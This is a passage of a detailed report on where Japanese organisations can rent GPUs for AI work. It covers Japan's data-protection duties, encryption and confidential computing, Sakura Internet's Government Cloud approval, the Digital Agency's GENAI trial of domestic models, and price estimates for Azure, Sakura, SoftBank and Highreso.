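Ordinary faults are a more likely cause of lost service, and using a Japanese operator does not protect the hospital from them. In its May presentation, Sakura listed a software fault that stopped its cloud for about nine hours in January 2022 and a power failure at Ishikari in March 2023.

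### Duties under Japan's personal-information law

The hospital has its own legal duties whichever service it chooses. Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information requires it to take necessary and appropriate steps to keep patients' data secure. If it entrusts the data to another company, it must supervise that company. It must also report serious leaks to the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, and notify the patients.

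Giving personal data to another organisation normally requires the person's consent, but contractors are an exception, so the hospital would not need to ask every patient before Sakura processed scans on its behalf. But if the recipient is abroad, the hospital must get consent or ensure that the recipient itself meets Japanese standards, unless Japan recognises the recipient's country as having equivalent protection, as it does for EU countries and Britain.

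Under the commission's guidance, a cloud company does not count as a recipient of personal data if its contract says it will not handle the data on its machines and suitable access controls support this. A bare-metal server that only the hospital's staff can log in to might qualify, but Sakura's AI Engine Private Edition, which Sakura builds and monitors for the customer, might not. In both cases, the hospital must still secure the data. If the provider is foreign, the commission also expects the hospital to understand that country's rules and take them into account.

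A US order alone would not establish that disclosure is lawful under Japanese law. The Act allows disclosure without consent when a law requires it, but lawyers generally take this to mean Japanese law. The hospital should therefore decide whether the risk is acceptable before it uploads any data, and record its reasons.

The Act covers only information about people. A manufacturer with secret gearbox designs would have to rely on trade-secret law, its contract and encryption.

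### Keys that the customer holds

Encryption can reduce the need to trust an operator or a foreign court. If the hospital encrypts its scans and keeps the only key, Microsoft or Sakura could hand over the files, but nobody could read them without it. De Bilbao told the French inquiry that Microsoft cannot supply readable data when the key is in the customer's own vault.

How well encryption protects data depends heavily on where the key is kept. According to Richard, ANSSI considers encryption insufficient protection against foreign laws because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. Sakura Internet lets customers of its own cloud create their own keys and bring them to its key management service or to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. Sakura says this protects data even from a malicious insider. It is a good defence for stored files, but a hospital that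 wanted complete separation would keep the key on its own premises.

Customer-held keys do not protect data during processing. A GPU cannot train a model on encrypted scans, so the hospital's software has to use the key to decrypt them in the server's memory, where somebody with enough access to the machine could copy them. This is a serious gap because training can last for weeks.

Keys also don't protect the records that Microsoft needs to run its service, such as who signed in and when. But if the hospital withdraws the key, neither company can open the stored files again unless someone has kept a readable copy.

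### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to protect data in use. In the common version, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. SAKURA internet explains in slides that even the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, cannot read that memory. Customers can use the protection without writing special software. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

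Nvidia Confidential Computing encrypts the scans as they move from the processor to the GPU and blocks the host machine from reading the GPU's memory.

Before sending any scans, the hospital has to check that these protections are on. It would ask for an attestation report, which is a record of the chips' settings and loaded software, signed by the chips. The hospital would verify the signatures and compare the record with what it expected. It would release the key to the protected machine only if both checks passed, and the machine would then decrypt the scans internally. If Sakura had changed the software or turned off the protection, the check should fail and the scans would stay encrypted.

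In a joint service, the hospital would also have to control what runs inside the protected machine. Confidential computing keeps the host from reading the data, but it does not stop a program the hospital has allowed inside. If a Microsoft management agent ran there with administrator rights, it could read the scans. The hospital would need to keep such agents outside or limit their rights, which might make Azure less convenient to use.

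### The test by Sakura and Acompany

Sakura tested this technology on its GPUs with Acompany, a Japanese company that specialises in confidential computing. On 23 June 2026, the two announced that they had run a model on Koukaryoku PHY, Sakura's bare-metal service, using H200 GPUs with both Nvidia Confidential Computing and Intel TDX turned on. クラウド Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026) reports that the data stayed hidden from the data-centre operator. The companies said nobody had verified this combination in a Japanese data centre before.

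The main result was simply that the set-up worked. This is useful because Sakura used hardware it already rents out. According to SAKURA internet (2025), each server on the H200 plan has eight H200 GPUs and Intel Xeon Platinum 8580 processors. H200s make up about a fifth of Sakura's fleet, so in principle the company could offer this protection on a fair number of machines.

The test covered inference, which means using a finished model. The Osaka hospital wants to train one, which involves far more data and usually several GPUs. Nvidia's protection does not encrypt the fast links between H200 GPUs; Nvidia added that encryption with the Blackwell generation. The hospital would also need to know how much encryption slows its own job, since the slowdown depends on how often data moves between the CPU and the GPU.

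The announced set-up also did not include Azure, so the result does not show whether Microsoft's management software would work with the protection, or whether the data would stay hidden from Microsoft as well as from Sakura.

Someone with physical access to a server can break into some protected environments. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from machines protected by Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The keys let them forge attestation reports and undermine Nvidia's protection too. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection.

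This is a problem for a technology meant to keep out a data centre's operator, who has physical access to every server. The attack needs skill, time and deliberate tampering, so confidential computing would still stop a curious administrator or an intruder working over the network. Operators would also find it much harder to comply quietly with a demand for data. But the hospital would still need locked racks, cameras and an operator it broadly trusts.

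It would also have to trust the American chipmakers. In *Confidential Computing for Sovereign AI*, Takeharu Kondo and Shuzo Ueki of Acompany (2026) accept this dependence and argue that sovereignty should mean control of trust rather than ownership. On this view, a Japanese hospital can use foreign chips if it can check for itself what they are doing. Acompany (2026) has released its checking software, Humane Attestation, as open source so that anyone can inspect it. Acompany has an interest in the argument because it sells confidential computing, but the argument is sensible for a country that buys nearly all its AI chips abroad. It is less convincing about supply, because checking chips does not prevent anyone from cutting off deliveries.

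Customers should also ask which product a promise refers to. Sakura told the ministry in May that it already offers confidential computing. The sample code in SAKURA internet's *confidential-computing* shows that its cloud has a confidential virtual machine plan that uses AMD SEV-SNP. That plan is a different set-up from the GPU test and would not protect scans on an H200.

### What to ask for in the contract

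A customer with sensitive data should get written answers to these questions before it uploads anything:

- Which company signs the contract, and which country's law and courts govern it? A Japanese subsidiary's signature does not remove the American parent's obligations.
- Does the promise to keep data in Japan cover staff identities, logs, backups and files sent to support, or only the training data?
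- Which employees of each company can reach the machines, and from which countries? The customer should receive a record each time one of them does.
- Can Microsoft only send jobs to the partner's cluster, or does it have administrator rights there?
- If a foreign authority demands data, will the company refer it to the customer, give notice and contest the demand in court? If the law forbids notice, will the company tell the customer once the ban ends?
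- Who creates the encryption keys, where are they, and can the customer withdraw them without anyone's permission?
- Is confidential computing available for the exact GPU and type of job the customer needs, and can the customer run the attestation check itself?
- On what grounds can each company suspend the service, and how much notice must it give? The customer should have a direct login with the partner that works without Microsoft.
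- When the contract ends or a company suspends the account, how long does the customer have to retrieve its data and models, and how will each company prove that it has deleted its copies?

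## What Sakura's Government Cloud status does and does not prove

Sakura no Cloud is one of the five clouds in the Digital Agency's Government Cloud. That approval gives public bodies good evidence about Sakura's general cloud, but it does not cover a joint service with Azure and probably does not cover most of Sakura's GPUs.

### How the government approves a cloud

In November 2025 the Digital Agency's chief cloud officer described Government Cloud as privately run clouds that meet technical requirements, combined with tools for governing how public bodies use them. The agency signs a contract with each provider, and a ministry can then choose one without holding its own tender.

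Local governments, independent administrative agencies and private companies that run public information systems can use Government Cloud too. Neither national bodies nor local governments have to choose it. But since a change in the law in December 2024, national bodies have had to consider it when they build a system, while local governments only have to make an effort to consider it, according to a Digital Agency request for information (2025).

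For fiscal 2026, the agency accepted applications from 26 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. Its staff compared each written proposal with the requirements and could call applicants in for questions. Under its application rules, the agency publishes the names of successful services but tells only the applicant about a rejection. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether another Japanese company applied and was rejected.

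The agency's specification for that round has 305 technical requirements, plus six for generative AI. One basic condition is registration under ISMAP, the government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services before public bodies buy them. A provider must develop and run its basic services itself, including user management and monitoring, but it may use other companies' products for data analysis, advanced security and generative AI.

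The terms also cover some risks that a private customer would have to negotiate over. Japanese law normally governs the contract, and disputes go to the Tokyo District Court. Providers need data centres in widely separated parts of Japan, in case of a large earthquake or power failure. They should normally give a year's notice before ending a service, and must confirm in writing that they have erased the data. A manufacturer that rents a GPU server from Sakura does not get these terms automatically, because they are part of the agency's contract.

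Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also have Government Cloud contracts, so approval does not show that a cloud is beyond the reach of foreign law.

### Sakura's route to approval

The agency first chose Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, based on about 350 requirements, according to ITPro's *AWS and Google win Japanese government cloud contract*. Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud Infrastructure joined later. In November 2023 the agency selected Sakura no Cloud on condition that it meet all 305 of that year's requirements by the end of March 2026.

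This approval was unusual because Sakura still had to build much of what the agency was approving. The agency checked Sakura's progress every few months and published the results. At the end of January 2024, it found delays in some items but expected Sakura to catch up. The Digital Agency's *Government cloud* lists later checks through December 2024, none of which found a delay that threatened the plan.

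A progress chart from the Digital Agency (2026) shows that Sakura had divided the work into 122 tasks, covering databases, backup, encryption keys, access control, defence against attacks and tools for moving data to another provider. By 26 December 2025 it had finished 116, including confidential computing, which it had completed only two weeks earlier.

Of the six unfinished tasks, two concerned storage, one concerned monitoring logs and settings, and three concerned security certification, including ISMAP. Sakura no Cloud had been on the ISMAP register since December 2021, so the ISMAP work was presumably meant to add the new functions to its registration.

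Sakura met the deadline. On 27 March 2026, SAKURA internet (2026) announced that the agency had confirmed its cloud met all 305 requirements and had formally adopted it. The agency also selected Sakura for fiscal 2026, alongside the four American companies. Jiji Press' *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as “Govt Cloud” Provider* (2026) reports that the government wanted a domestic provider for economic security.

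Sakura's president, Tanaka, said in the announcement that the fiscal 2026 selection came with its own condition, but he did not explain it. Since the agency had just confirmed the 305 requirements, the condition most likely concerns the six for generative AI. The specification lets a provider join before its ISMAP registration covers generative AI functions, but the provider cannot offer them through Government Cloud until the registration covers them. If that has not happened by the end of March 2028, the agency will cancel the contract.

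Sakura was probably still the only Japanese provider in Government Cloud in early December 2026. The agency last addressed this in July, when it called Sakura no Cloud the only domestically developed service in the program, and it does not appear to have announced another selection since. On 27 November, 福澤 (2026), in *公共分野に「Backlogオンプレミス×さくらのクラウド」の選択肢 国産2社がタッグ*, described Sakura no Cloud as selected for fiscal 2026 but did not say whether any other Japanese cloud had joined it.

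### How much public bodies use it

The agency's chief cloud officer said use of Government Cloud grew from 44 (presumably systems) in fiscal 2022 to more than 4,500 by July 2025. These figures cover all providers, and Sakura's share must have been zero or close to it, because the agency did not plan to open Sakura no Cloud to users until fiscal 2026.

No published breakdown seems to exist for the period since then. The agency should have the data, because its specification requires every provider to report usage each month. Until the agency publishes that data, outsiders can't tell how many ministries or cities have moved a system to Sakura.

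Sakura starts well behind competitors such as AWS. A city that has already moved its tax records to AWS has little reason to move them again just because a Japanese cloud is now available. Sakura has a better opportunity with new systems and with work for which the government specifically wants a domestic supplier.

Public bodies that choose Sakura still have to plan for failures. In May Sakura Internet told the communications ministry's working group that it has two zones in Tokyo and three in Ishikari. It advised telecom companies to keep spare virtual machines running in another zone, because it could not guarantee enough capacity to restart everyone's machines quickly after a large failure. It also said it would rather begin with telecom companies' peripheral systems than with their core networks. The same caution is sensible for a ministry, even though Sakura no Cloud has passed the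 government's checks.

### Which GPUs the approval covers

The agency approved Sakura no Cloud. The joint service that Sakura Internet and Microsoft Japan are studying would use Sakura's "AI computing base", which only partly overlaps with Sakura no Cloud.

Sakura no Cloud has some GPUs of its own. A brochure from SAKURA internet (2025) lists GPU servers among its products, and customers can rent virtual machines with H100s in one of the Ishikari zones. But Koukaryoku PHY, the bare-metal service, is a separate product. Although customers need a Sakura no Cloud project to order it, SAKURA internet tells them to use an additional connection service to link the two over a local network.

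The progress chart includes a task for AI functions, which Sakura completed on 18 December 2025, but no task specifically for GPUs. Completing the AI task does not show which chips or products the government can use.

| Service | Government Cloud status |
|---|---|
| Sakura no Cloud's general services | Approved |
| GPU virtual machines within Sakura no Cloud | Probably usable, but Sakura should confirm the exact plan |
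| Koukaryoku PHY bare-metal servers | Separate product; no sign that the approval covers it |
| Joint service with Azure | Not approved, and without a published design to assess |

A ministry that wants to train a model on Sakura's newest GPUs should ask for written confirmation that the server plan it would use is part of the approved service, because Sakura's Government Cloud status does not by itself show that it is.

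### What a joint service would need

If the ministry wanted to use Azure to adapt a language model on Sakura's GPUs, the combination would have to qualify in its own right under the fiscal 2026 specification, even though Azure and Sakura no Cloud are each approved.

The specification allows several companies to apply together, but one must lead, provide all the basic services itself, and take charge of governance, billing and faults. The others may contribute only to the part of the service that includes data analysis, advanced security and generative AI. All the companies must be on the ISMAP register and agree in writing how to divide responsibility and costs.

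If Microsoft led, Sakura's GPUs might not qualify. A model that Sakura hosted and ran for the ministry might count as a generative AI function, but a bare server looks more like basic computing, which Microsoft would have to supply itself. The agency does not appear to have ruled on such a case.

Microsoft could instead try to offer Sakura's GPUs as a third-party product within Azure. This is also possible only for the more advanced functions and would require an independent audit. The ministry would have to get everything through its existing arrangement with Microsoft, with one bill, one support desk and the government's own sign-in system. Microsoft would be responsible for any faults.

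These rules would settle much of what the companies have left open about billing and support. But Microsoft would be responsible for machines in Hokkaido that it does not run, and might reasonably want more control over them. Giving Microsoft that control would weaken the case for having a Japanese operator.

SoftBank would start at a disadvantage because it is not one of the five Government Cloud providers. It could still take part in a joint application led by Microsoft if the service it contributed had ISMAP registration.

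A joint service could also reach public bodies without joining Government Cloud, because they have to consider Government Cloud but don't have to use it. They would still normally want ISMAP registration, which covers specific services, not a company's whole range. For example, Telecompaper's *IIJ adds six services to Japanese govt cloud procurement programmes* reports that Internet Initiative Japan, another Japanese provider, added three more services to the register, including one for managed databases. Those registrations did not make the company a Government Cloud provider.

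Software does not gain registration by running on an approved cloud either. Nulab, the Japanese maker of the project-management tool Backlog, began working towards ISMAP registration for it in June 2026. In November, Nulab started helping public bodies install separate copies on Sakura no Cloud, so they can use Backlog before Nulab's own cloud version is registered. The public bodies manage these copies themselves or pay a contractor to do it. Microsoft's management software would also need its own assessment, wherever the GPUs were.

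A quick approval is unlikely. Sakura needed more than two years to turn its conditional selection into a final one, even though it already had a working cloud with ISMAP registration. Microsoft and Sakura both know the process, which helps, but they would first have to settle on a design that auditors could examine.

### Japanese models on a Japanese cloud

The government has also found a use for Sakura that does not involve Azure, in the Digital Agency's internal AI system, GENAI. Civil servants use GENAI to draft documents, translate, search laws and analyse past answers to parliament. They can enter moderately confidential information if their ministry's rules allow it.

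The agency is running the pilot for about 180,000 employees across all ministries. About 100,000 of them got access on 29 May 2026, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). As of March, employees could choose between one model from Amazon and two from Anthropic for general chat, according to the agency's September slides.

In May the agency also signed contracts for five Japanese models: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, SoftBank's Sarashina3 mini, NEC's cotomi v3, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime (Digital Agency, 2026).

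In July the Digital Agency announced that it would run three domestic foundation models on Sakura no Cloud: tsuzumi 2, Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* calls this the government's first official use of Sakura no Cloud within Government Cloud. SoftBank's model is in the wider programme but not in this part of the trial.

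The agency planned to have the test environment ready by August and run several rounds of tests from September to November. Civil servants at the agency and several ministries would see answers from different models without knowing which model produced each one, and pick the one they preferred. The comparison includes the foreign models already in GENAI. The agency is also assessing whether the models and Sakura's cloud are reliable and worth the cost.

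Blind comparison stops staff from favouring a model because it is Japanese or famous. But a civil servant may still prefer a fluent answer that gets a point of law wrong. When it selects models, the agency also plans to test them separately for legal knowledge, reasoning and false statements.

The 180,000 figure is for GENAI as a whole. The agency has not said how many people are testing the three models on Sakura's machines, or how many GPUs they use. The trial may not need many GPUs. Takane 32B has about 32 billion parameters, judging by its name, and at two bytes per parameter it would take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. Serving many people at once would require more. The trial is therefore better evidence that the government wants domestic AI than that government use will fill Sakura's data centres.

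Paid work could follow. The Digital Agency's March timetable, *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), schedules a summary of results for winter 2026 and purchases of the best models from fiscal 2027. By September the agency planned to invite bids in November and run further tests before choosing. Sakura would benefit if the winning models ran on its cloud, but the agency has not promised this.

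GENAI calls the models on Sakura's cloud much as an application on Azure could call a partner's model. The agency plans to release a free software package in about February 2027, with templates for setting up models on Sakura's infrastructure and calling them from GENAI. A city could then copy the arrangement, but it would have to obtain the models separately.

The agency says its principle is to use only Government Cloud for GENAI. Microsoft could offer models through Azure under its existing approval, and Sakura is already taking part under its own approval. A joint service would need approval before it could compete for the same work.

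## What was available by December 2026, and how to choose

Neither joint service appears to have opened by early December 2026. Microsoft and its partners do not seem to have announced a trial, product page, price, customer or launch date for either one, but they do not seem to have dropped the plan. Eight months is not long for a project that began, at least at Sakura, as a study. A passing remark at one of the partners' autumn results briefings would be easy to miss, so those are the first place for a prospective customer to look.

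### Sakura since April

Sakura still sells its GPUs under its own name. *GPU Bare Metal Server Koukaryoku PHY*, the product page for its main GPU service, lists servers with H100s, H200s or B200s and does not mention Azure. Customers open a Sakura account, pay Sakura's invoice and then receive setup instructions.

Sakura probably did not expect much income from the joint service in its first year. In April it forecast that sales would grow 27.5% in the year to March 2027. It attributed the growth to continued heavy use of its existing GPUs and to wider sales channels after its adoption for the Government Cloud, and did not mention Microsoft in that summary. In August, 茶山 discussed in Toyo Keizai what Sakura might gain from the tie-up in the medium to long term.

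### SoftBank since April

SoftBank has made more visible progress, but on its own product, AI Data Center GPU Cloud. SoftBank announced it in May, about seven weeks after Miyakawa's promise to Azure customers. The announcement included a supportive comment from an Nvidia vice president but did not mention Microsoft.

In July, クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、「AIデータセンター GPUクラウド」2026年10月提供開始* (2026) repeated the October launch date for SoftBank's GPU cloud, but SoftBank does not seem to have confirmed the launch since. If the Azure connection is built on the GPU cloud, a delay to the GPU cloud would also delay the joint service.

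### Signs of delivery

Five signs would show that a joint service is becoming real. They run from weakest to strongest:

1. A signed development agreement would commit the companies to building something, but they could still cancel it or change the design.
2. A technical preview would let customers test sign-in, data transfer and logs. Providers rarely promise much reliability at this stage, and a preview can last a long time.
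3. A public price and a service-level promise would let a customer budget for the service and claim compensation when it fails.
4. A named customer would show that somebody outside the three companies trusts the service with real work. A paying customer is better evidence than a trial in which the suppliers' engineers help.
5. GPUs reserved for Azure users would show that customers can actually get machines. The companies would need to state the number, the chip model and the date.

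Reserved GPUs come last because a service with a price and a famous customer can still be full. This is a serious risk at Sakura, whose GPUs were all in use in July.

The signs may not appear in this order. Sakura's own Koukaryoku PHY has a service-level agreement and, according to Telecompaper, Sakana AI as a customer, but Sakura gives prices only on request. SoftBank's GPU cloud had a named trial user, Yaskawa Electric, before it had a public price. Neither joint service has publicly shown even the first sign.

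Sakura's Rubin servers, due in January 2027, should be its first large batch of new GPUs since the April announcement. If Sakura rents them all to direct customers, Azure users will probably have to wait.

### Where to get GPUs in Japan now

**Azure's Japanese regions.** Azure is the simplest choice for a company that already uses it. Cloud Mercato's *Standard_ND96isr_H100_v5 by Microsoft Azure*, a page on a price-tracking site, lists a machine with eight H100s in Japan East, the region around Tokyo. It costs 45% more there than in Azure's East US region. A listed machine may not be available, and customers normally need Microsoft to approve a GPU quota for the region.

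It is less clear whether Azure offers H200s in Japan. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026) reported in November that racks of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation were running in Azure data centres. That report describes Azure as a whole, so a Japanese customer would need to ask which region has them.

Microsoft does not support live migration for Azure's H200 machine, so it cannot move a running machine to other hardware without stopping it. This is a drawback for long jobs. A customer training a model for weeks should save progress often, as on any of these services.

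The terms for Koukaryoku PHY, Sakura Internet's GPU service, limit how many servers a customer can order. Under SAKURA internet's *高火力 PHYサービス約款*, Sakura can also refuse, without giving a reason, an applicant it believes is on an export-control list, such as the economy ministry's list of foreign users of concern. Sakura warns that customers cannot move a server to another region or zone once they are using it.

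The internet connection could be a bigger problem. The H200 plan includes a 100 megabit per second line, and SAKURA internet offers upgrades only to 500. The gearbox manufacturer with 50 TB of factory data would need 46 days to upload it over the standard line, and more than nine days over the fastest upgrade. The data also would not fit on the server's drives, which hold about 31 TB.

Sakura sells a separate storage server that solves both problems. It holds 61 TB as standard and has a 20-gigabit internet connection, although Sakura does not guarantee the speed. The manufacturer would need to include the server in the quote, along with a fast enough line from its factory.

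Customers without specialist engineers can use Sakura ONE, the managed supercomputer. SAKURA internet's *マネージドHPCクラスタサービスさくらONE* lists up to 55 servers with eight H200 GPUs each, which customers reserve by the day for at least 30 days. Sakura manages the job scheduler and replaces faulty servers. Each customer has its own computing servers but shares the login servers, storage system and network with others. Customers are responsible for their own file permissions, and Sakura recommends Koukaryoku PHY to anyone who wants exclusive use. A hospital with patient scans should probably choose Koukaryoku PHY.

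**SoftBank's GPU cloud** would suit a company that wants Japanese-run GPUs but does not want to manage Kubernetes. Until SoftBank confirms that the service is open, such a company should ask about reserved GPU servers instead.

SoftBank may also have less capacity to spare than its size suggests, because a domestic AI project may compete with outside customers for its GPUs. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Japan's government has committed up to ¥1 trillion over five years, including ¥387.3 billion in fiscal 2026, to a domestic AI model from a consortium led by SoftBank.

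**Customer-owned hardware.** A company that buys its own server controls who has access to it and can keep it as long as it likes. But the company has to find a room with enough power and cooling, hire people to run the server, and absorb the loss if the project ends early. To connect an H200 server to Azure, it would probably need Azure Arc rather than Azure Local.

| | Azure in Japan | Sakura's Koukaryoku PHY | SoftBank's GPU cloud | Own hardware |
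|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | H100s listed; H200s unconfirmed | H100s, H200s and B200s, if a server is free | Planned for October; opening unconfirmed | After purchase and installation |
| Operator | Microsoft | Sakura runs the site; the customer runs the software | SoftBank | The customer or a contractor |
| Software | Azure's tools | The customer's choice | Kubernetes and hosted models | The customer's choice |
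| Commitment | By the hour, or a year for a discount | Payment in advance; length depends on the quote | Not published | The full purchase price |
| Exit | Stop the machine and pay to move data out | Copy data out before the contract ends | Not published | Sell or reuse the server |

### The price of eight H200s for a month

Buyers cannot directly compare Azure in Japan with Sakura using public prices. Sakura provides quotes on request for both Koukaryoku PHY and Sakura ONE, and Spheron, a vendor that writes about cloud GPU prices, says Azure's standard pricing pages show no price for the H200 machine. But buyers have enough information to make rough estimates.

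The closest public Azure price is $142.56 an hour for a Linux machine with eight H100s in Japan East. Running it nonstop for a month (about 730 hours) costs about $104,070, or about ¥16.8 million at ¥161 to the dollar. That exchange rate is implied by Chen, who equated ¥1 trillion with about $6.2 billion in July.

The trackers disagree even about US prices for H200s. CloudPrice's *Standard_ND96isr_H200_v5* lists $118 an hour in the cheapest US regions, while Spheron lists $84.80 for the same regions and cites CloudPrice as its source. Other prices in the two lists differ by the same factor of 1.39, so Microsoft probably changed its prices everywhere at once between the dates the two were recorded. The lists do not make clear which price is current.

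If the price in Japan is 1.45 times that in the cheapest US regions, as it is for H100s, eight H200s would cost between $122.96 and $171.10 an hour there. CloudPrice hides most region names but lists two regions at $171.10. One of them may well be in Japan, though the matching price does not prove it. Cloud Mercato names ten other regions with the H200 machine, and the closest to Japan is Korea South.

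Over a 730-hour month, that range comes to ¥14.5 million to ¥20.1 million. A long commitment would reduce it. Cloud Mercato's *Standard_ND96isr_H200_v5 by Microsoft Azure* shows a 36% discount in one US region for a one-year commitment. The same discount in Japan would cut the higher estimate to about ¥12.9 million a month, but the customer would have to pay for all 12 months.

Sakura forecast ¥18.4 billion in GPU sales for fiscal 2026 and had about 5,400 GPUs in April, which suggests that it charges an average of roughly ¥284,000 per GPU per month, or ¥2.3 million for eight. That average covers three generations of chips and includes large customers on long contracts, so a company renting one server for one month should expect to pay more.

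Highreso, another Japanese company that rents out GPUs, publishes its prices. In 2025 it charged ¥2.53 million a month before tax for a server with H200s, according to a company announcement carried by ANTARA News. GPUs were plentiful in Japan that year, so the price may have risen since. In May 2026 it listed the newer B200 at about ¥22 per GPU per minute, including tax (Highreso, 2026). Eight B200s would cost about ¥7.7 million for 730 hours, and storing 50 TB for 30 days would add almost ¥1.2 million.

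| Offer | Price for a month | Terms | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, eight H100s in Japan East | ¥16.8 million | By the hour | Virtual machine with Linux; lasting storage and data transfer out are extra |
| Azure, eight H200s in Japan | ¥14.5 million to ¥20.1 million (estimate) | By the hour, if available | The same, with more GPU memory |
| Sakura, eight H200s | No public price; probably above ¥2.3 million | Payment in advance | Whole server with 31 TB of drives and a 100-megabit line |
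| Highreso, eight H200s | ¥2.53 million (2025) | Monthly contract | Server in Japan; tax is extra |
| Highreso, eight B200s | ¥7.7 million (May 2026) | Prepaid points, used by the minute | GPU time on a managed cluster; storage is extra |

At the estimated Azure prices, Azure costs several times more per hour than a Japanese monthly contract, but less for short jobs. The ¥2.53 million monthly contract price would buy roughly 90 to 130 hours on Azure. A team that needs eight H200s for two working days a week would pay less on Azure, provided it turns the machine off between uses.

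Buying a server makes sense only over several years. SAKURA internet's *2025年3月期第２四半期 決算説明資料* (2024) put the cost of 1,072 H200s at ¥8.43 billion, or about ¥63 million for eight. Highreso's three-year discount in 2025 brought the rent down to about ¥1.6 million a month, or ¥58 million over the term. Renting for three years cost slightly less than Sakura's bulk purchase price, and an owner would still have to pay for electricity and repairs. For buying to be cheaper, a company would have to use its server for more than three years or resell it at a good price.

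### Which option suits which need

Azure is usually the best choice for a company that wants to try an idea for a few days, because the company's staff already have accounts and can stop paying within the hour. The company should first check that it can accept the risk of foreign authorities gaining legal access to the data.

The gearbox manufacturer has a bigger job and wants a Japanese operator. If it has engineers who can run a server, Koukaryoku PHY with the storage server is a better fit and probably much cheaper than a month on Azure. If not, it could use Sakura ONE and buy extra storage. In either case, it should ask for a delivery date before planning around the quoted price.

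A company that only needs to run a finished model can avoid most of this work with Sakura's AI Engine Private Edition, which Telecompaper describes as fully managed. SoftBank's Cloud PF Type A is a reasonable choice for confidential documents if Sarashina is good enough for the task.

Developers who train language models all year should get quotes for long contracts from several Japanese providers. They could also ask SoftBank for reserved GB200 racks, which suit large training jobs better than separate servers do. Owning hardware is most attractive to an organisation that cannot give any outside operator access to its data, even if renting would cost less.

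### What a joint service would add

The main benefit would be convenience. The manufacturer's engineers could use their Microsoft accounts and familiar tools on GPUs that Sakura or SoftBank runs, perhaps with one bill and one support desk. Today they would have to manage a second supplier themselves. A skilled team could get some of this convenience now by attaching a Sakura server to Azure through Azure Arc, but neither Microsoft nor Sakura has promised to support that combination.

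A joint service could eventually also offer stronger data protection. Salvator writes that Microsoft and Nvidia are working to extend confidential computing to bare-metal servers and whole racks, the two kinds of hardware that Sakura and SoftBank rent out. However, this work is part of Microsoft's own collaboration with Nvidia.

Price could determine whether customers use the joint service. If Azure users could rent eight H200s from Sakura for ¥3 million a month, few would pay several times as much for Microsoft's machines near Tokyo. Microsoft might therefore charge closer to its own prices for the partners' GPUs, or offer them only to customers who need a Japanese operator. At Azure's current prices, many companies would be better off going to Sakura directly.

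A company that needs GPUs this winter has little reason to wait for a joint service. It can rent from one of these providers now and move later if it packages its training software in containers and keeps its own copy of the data. Signing a multi-year contract to get a discount makes sense only if the company would be happy to stay with that provider anyway.
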